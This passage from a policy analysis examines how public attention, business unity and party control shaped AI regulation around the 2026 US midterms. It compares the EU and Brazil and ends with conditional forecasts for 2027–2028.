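These polls fit the experiments on bank scandals, in which news coverage increased support for regulation. But the polls weren't experiments, and the incidents, the executives' warnings and the campaign advertisements all reached the public within about four months, so the polls can't show how much each one affected opinion.

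Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records in favour of accelerating AI. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, and that share may also have been high. The parties' average positions were close on most AI questions, but not on data centres.

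The effect of campaign spending is also hard to judge. By Gage's count, campaign groups that favour AI safeguards spent $44.4 million and groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Two of the pro-safeguard groups set out to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost, but a group that picks vulnerable candidates will have a good record in a landslide whether or not its spending changes votes.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The single-issue polls support this view, but AI may still have contributed to other grievances. In South Carolina, the Democratic challenger ran ads attacking Senator Darlene Graham as "Data Center Darline". Graham had taken $4.5 million from AI interests, and she lost. The ads told the kind of story that changed opinions most consistently in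 Culpepper's surveys, one that links a scandal to political capture.

What politicians believe about the election may affect legislation more than what caused the result. Officials' beliefs about investment play a similar role in Fairfield's account of structural power. Merchant quotes a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran anti-technology or anti-data-centre advertisements. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Members who campaigned this way and won have reason to think the issue helped them, whether or not it did.

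### Predictions from attention and business unity

The table's predictions depend on how closely the public is watching and whether business is united. Each is an inference from the studies and cases in earlier sections. No study has tested all four combinations.

| Attention | Business | Expected timing | Expected strength | Earlier case that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | United | A vote within months if a bill is ready, then gradual phase-in | The main duty survives, but business wins changes to its design | Chile's 2014 tax reform |
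| High | Divided, or mostly unaffected | A quick vote and a short lead time | Strict on the harm in the news, otherwise close to what supportive firms already do | The EU's ban on nudification apps |
| Low | United | No vote, or repeated postponement | Weak or voluntary | Dutch takeover rules |
| Low | Divided | Slow, because firms that disagree about content can agree on more time | A compromise among the largest firms, unless another industry gains from a strict rule | Colorado's 2024 AI Act |

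The predictions about strength have better support than those about timing. The Washington lobbying study found that prominent issues were hardly more likely than obscure ones to produce a new policy within two years. The prediction for cases where attention is high and business is united also has weak support, since Swiss business was united in both referendum campaigns but won only one.

American frontier safety law currently gets a lot of attention, and business is divided over it, with some developers supporting legislation while others fund its opponents. The EU's duties for hiring software and other high-risk systems probably get little attention and face a fairly united business community.

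These positions can change. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only specialists notice a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident of a quick solution. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as they grow bored or discouraged, and another issue replaces this one. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though still more than at the start, and any agencies governments created along the way may keep working.

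AI has clearly passed the alarming event, and there are signs of the third stage. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that technology shares fell sharply after the election on fears that data-centre construction would slow. People with pension funds may notice that cost.

Attention to AI could also outlast the usual cycle. Downs expected concern about the environment to fade more slowly than most because pollution is visible, affects nearly everyone and has wealthy culprits. Data centres and layoffs share most of those features. Catastrophic risk also has wealthy culprits, but it is invisible until something goes wrong, so attention to frontier safety may fall sooner than attention to AI as a whole.

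Business also tends to regain influence when work moves from the legislature to standards, audits and enforcement. The EU's late AI standards and the comments that changed American federal rules both fit this pattern. The move to technical work and the fall in attention reinforce each other, because technical work usually starts after the vote, when attention is likely to be falling. If Congress passed a law in mid-2027 and gave an agency a year to write the details, the agency would finish during the 2028 presidential campaign.

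### Why Congress did not act in September 2026

In September 2026, the public was worried, AI companies were divided, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for more oversight. The table predicts a quick vote under these conditions, but the prediction failed because Congress passed nothing.

It did not fail for lack of bills. Bullis (2026) counted dozens in the House and Senate in the middle of that month, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

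Party control is the simplest explanation, since public support for limits on AI does not help much if the people who schedule votes oppose them. President Trump dismissed the attempts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Republicans controlled both chambers, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes their priority as promoting AI development.

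A supporter of the salience theory could reply that public attention was not high. Fewer than one voter in 200 ranked AI as their top issue, and many trusted neither party on it, so Republican leaders had little reason to fear losing votes over it. That is a fair point, but we can't test the theory if we call attention "high" only when a law passes. We have to measure attention with a poll taken before the outcome.

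Veto points also explain part of the delay. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, asked why anyone expected Congress to deal with AI when it had not managed things like election security and the budget. A bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had also stalled repeatedly, although the cause is very popular. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, but voters were already losing money or getting sick, whereas the Hugging Face break-in had harmed few people directly.

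Structural power probably contributed, even though several of the largest firms were asking for rules. The president worried that slower development would help China, so the fear of lost investment no longer depended on companies expressing it. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned after the election that temporary bans on data centres could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. A requirement to audit models would cost far less, so this fear should be a weaker obstacle to a frontier safety law than to limits on construction.

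The executives' requests also need some scepticism, because a company can ask for regulation in general while opposing any particular text, and a federal law could free it from stricter state laws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for oversight, while its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which wants one federal law to displace state ones. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes the campaign spending as reflecting political divisions within the industry. Two days after the election, the Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition, asked the incoming Congress for AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The coalition may have concluded that a law was coming and that it would do better to help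 write it.

Some of the executives may have meant what they said. The test is whether they still support a bill once it includes fines, independent audits and minimum standards that leave stricter state laws in force.

Party control seems the most important of these explanations, and it points to a condition missing from the table. High attention produces a quick vote only if the people who control the agenda want one or expect refusing to hurt them. Brazil fits this too, since Hugo Motta scheduled the child protection bill within weeks of Felca's video but had less at stake in the AI bill. The November elections replaced the American agenda-setters, mostly for reasons other than AI. If Congress now passes a safety law, public attention to AI will be only part of the reason.

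### Noisy politics can produce poor rules

An issue that gets a lot of public attention may lead to a rule that mainly shows voters that politicians have acted. The White House Accord came two weeks after Trump's "conspiracy" remark, but it is voluntary and carries no statutory fines.

Attention can also lead lawmakers to regulate the wrong thing. A local ban on data centres may save a town from noise and higher bills, and enough bans could slow AI development for a while. But a company can train the same model with the same safeguards somewhere else. Irwin and colleagues argue that the new Congress has to pass AI policies that change how voters feel in their daily lives. A law that prevents a rare catastrophe will seldom do that, because voters don't notice when an accident has been prevented.

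Hurried drafting could also provoke a backlash like the one against ignition interlocks. But a law can pass quickly and still be well drafted if a text is ready. Brazil's child protection bill had been in Congress for almost three years before the video. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that the FRONTIER Act already exists as a bill with audits and transparency reports. Quiet periods therefore also help supporters of regulation, who can use them to write and negotiate a bill that a later scandal will help pass.

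### What to expect from 2027 to 2028

Forecasts that depend on attention need a measure fixed in advance, and the share of Americans who name AI as the most important problem in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is a reasonable choice. For a share of 3% in a sample the size of August's (1,215 people), the margin of error is about one percentage point. Below, attention is rising if the share reaches 5%, falling if it drops to 1% or less, and steady in between. This report has no equivalent figure for the EU or Brazil, so for them "rising" means a widely reported case of harm from AI, and "falling" means several months without one.

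| Decision | If attention rises | If attention holds | If attention falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act or a successor | Law by the end of 2027, with stricter testing and a floor for state laws | House passes a bill in 2027; any signed law comes late that year or in 2028 and limits some state rules | No law before the 2028 election |
| US minimum standards, due 31 January 2027 | On time and public, with outside checks | On time or a few weeks late, and close to existing company practice | Late, vague or unpublished |
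| EU high-risk duties, due 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Both dates hold | The 2027 date holds with gentle enforcement; the 2028 date is at risk | A new postponement |
| Brazil's AI bill | A narrow law on the harm in the news within weeks; the general bill still waits | A vote on a narrower text in the second half of 2027 | No vote in 2027 |

The FRONTIER Act lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trahan, one of its two authors, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party cannot wait until 2028. Hashim expects a stricter law within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models.

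That seems too fast. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Trump could still veto the result, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone votes. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists what an opposition Congress can do without the president, including investigations and pressure through spending negotiations. Either could make Trump more likely to sign, but both take time.

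Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Irwin and colleagues expect the size of the victory to split them, because so many kinds of Democrat won. Some members may also prefer campaigning on AI in 2028 to accepting a compromise that Trump can sign.

If Trump signs a strict law by the end of April 2027 while attention holds steady, these expectations give too much weight to veto points and too little to the election. If attention rises and neither chamber has voted on a frontier safety bill by the end of 2027, that would count against even the revised theory, since Democrats will control the agenda. A strict law that passes after AI has dropped to 1% in the poll would be evidence that committed parties matter more than current attention.

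The American minimum standards are due in eight weeks, so attention has little time to change unless there is another serious incident. A long delay would be embarrassing because the deadline is public and the companies are few and well known. Softening the content would be easier than delaying it, because standards for internal controls are technical and the six companies know more about their own controls than the officials do. The most likely outcome is a document that mostly describes what the companies already do.

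The research claims that business regains influence over technical work when attention holds or falls. The standards would be important evidence against this claim if, in such a period, they included tests that a company can fail and let auditors report failures outside the company. A missed deadline while attention is rising would count against the prediction of quick action.

The last EU amendment took eight months from proposal to law. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose another delay by about the beginning of April 2027 to move the December 2027 date, and by the beginning of December 2027 to move the August 2028 date. A faster procedure could let it propose later. Spring 2027 is therefore the first real test of the prediction. If the standards are again late and nobody outside the industry is paying attention, business has a good chance of another postponement, because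 it would be asking for the same thing for the same reason.

Enforcement is harder to predict. National authorities could keep the date but not fine anyone for a year. Two outcomes would count against these expectations. Both dates could hold, with prompt fines, despite late standards and low attention, or the EU could delay the hiring rules again soon after a scandal about hiring software.

An early vote on Brazil's AI bill is unlikely whether attention rises or falls, because the deputies who take office in February 2027 must choose the Chamber's president and set up a new committee on the bill. More attention would not settle the copyright dispute between artists and AI developers, and the child protection law suggests that Congress can respond to a scandal with a separate, narrower bill. If deputies pass the general bill in the first half of 2027 without a scandal or a copyright deal,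 attention and the copyright dispute mattered less than assumed here, and the 2026 elections or the Chamber's leadership mattered more. If a case as shocking as Felca's involves AI and the Chamber has not voted on a bill in response within three months, the quick vote on the child protection law was probably an exception.
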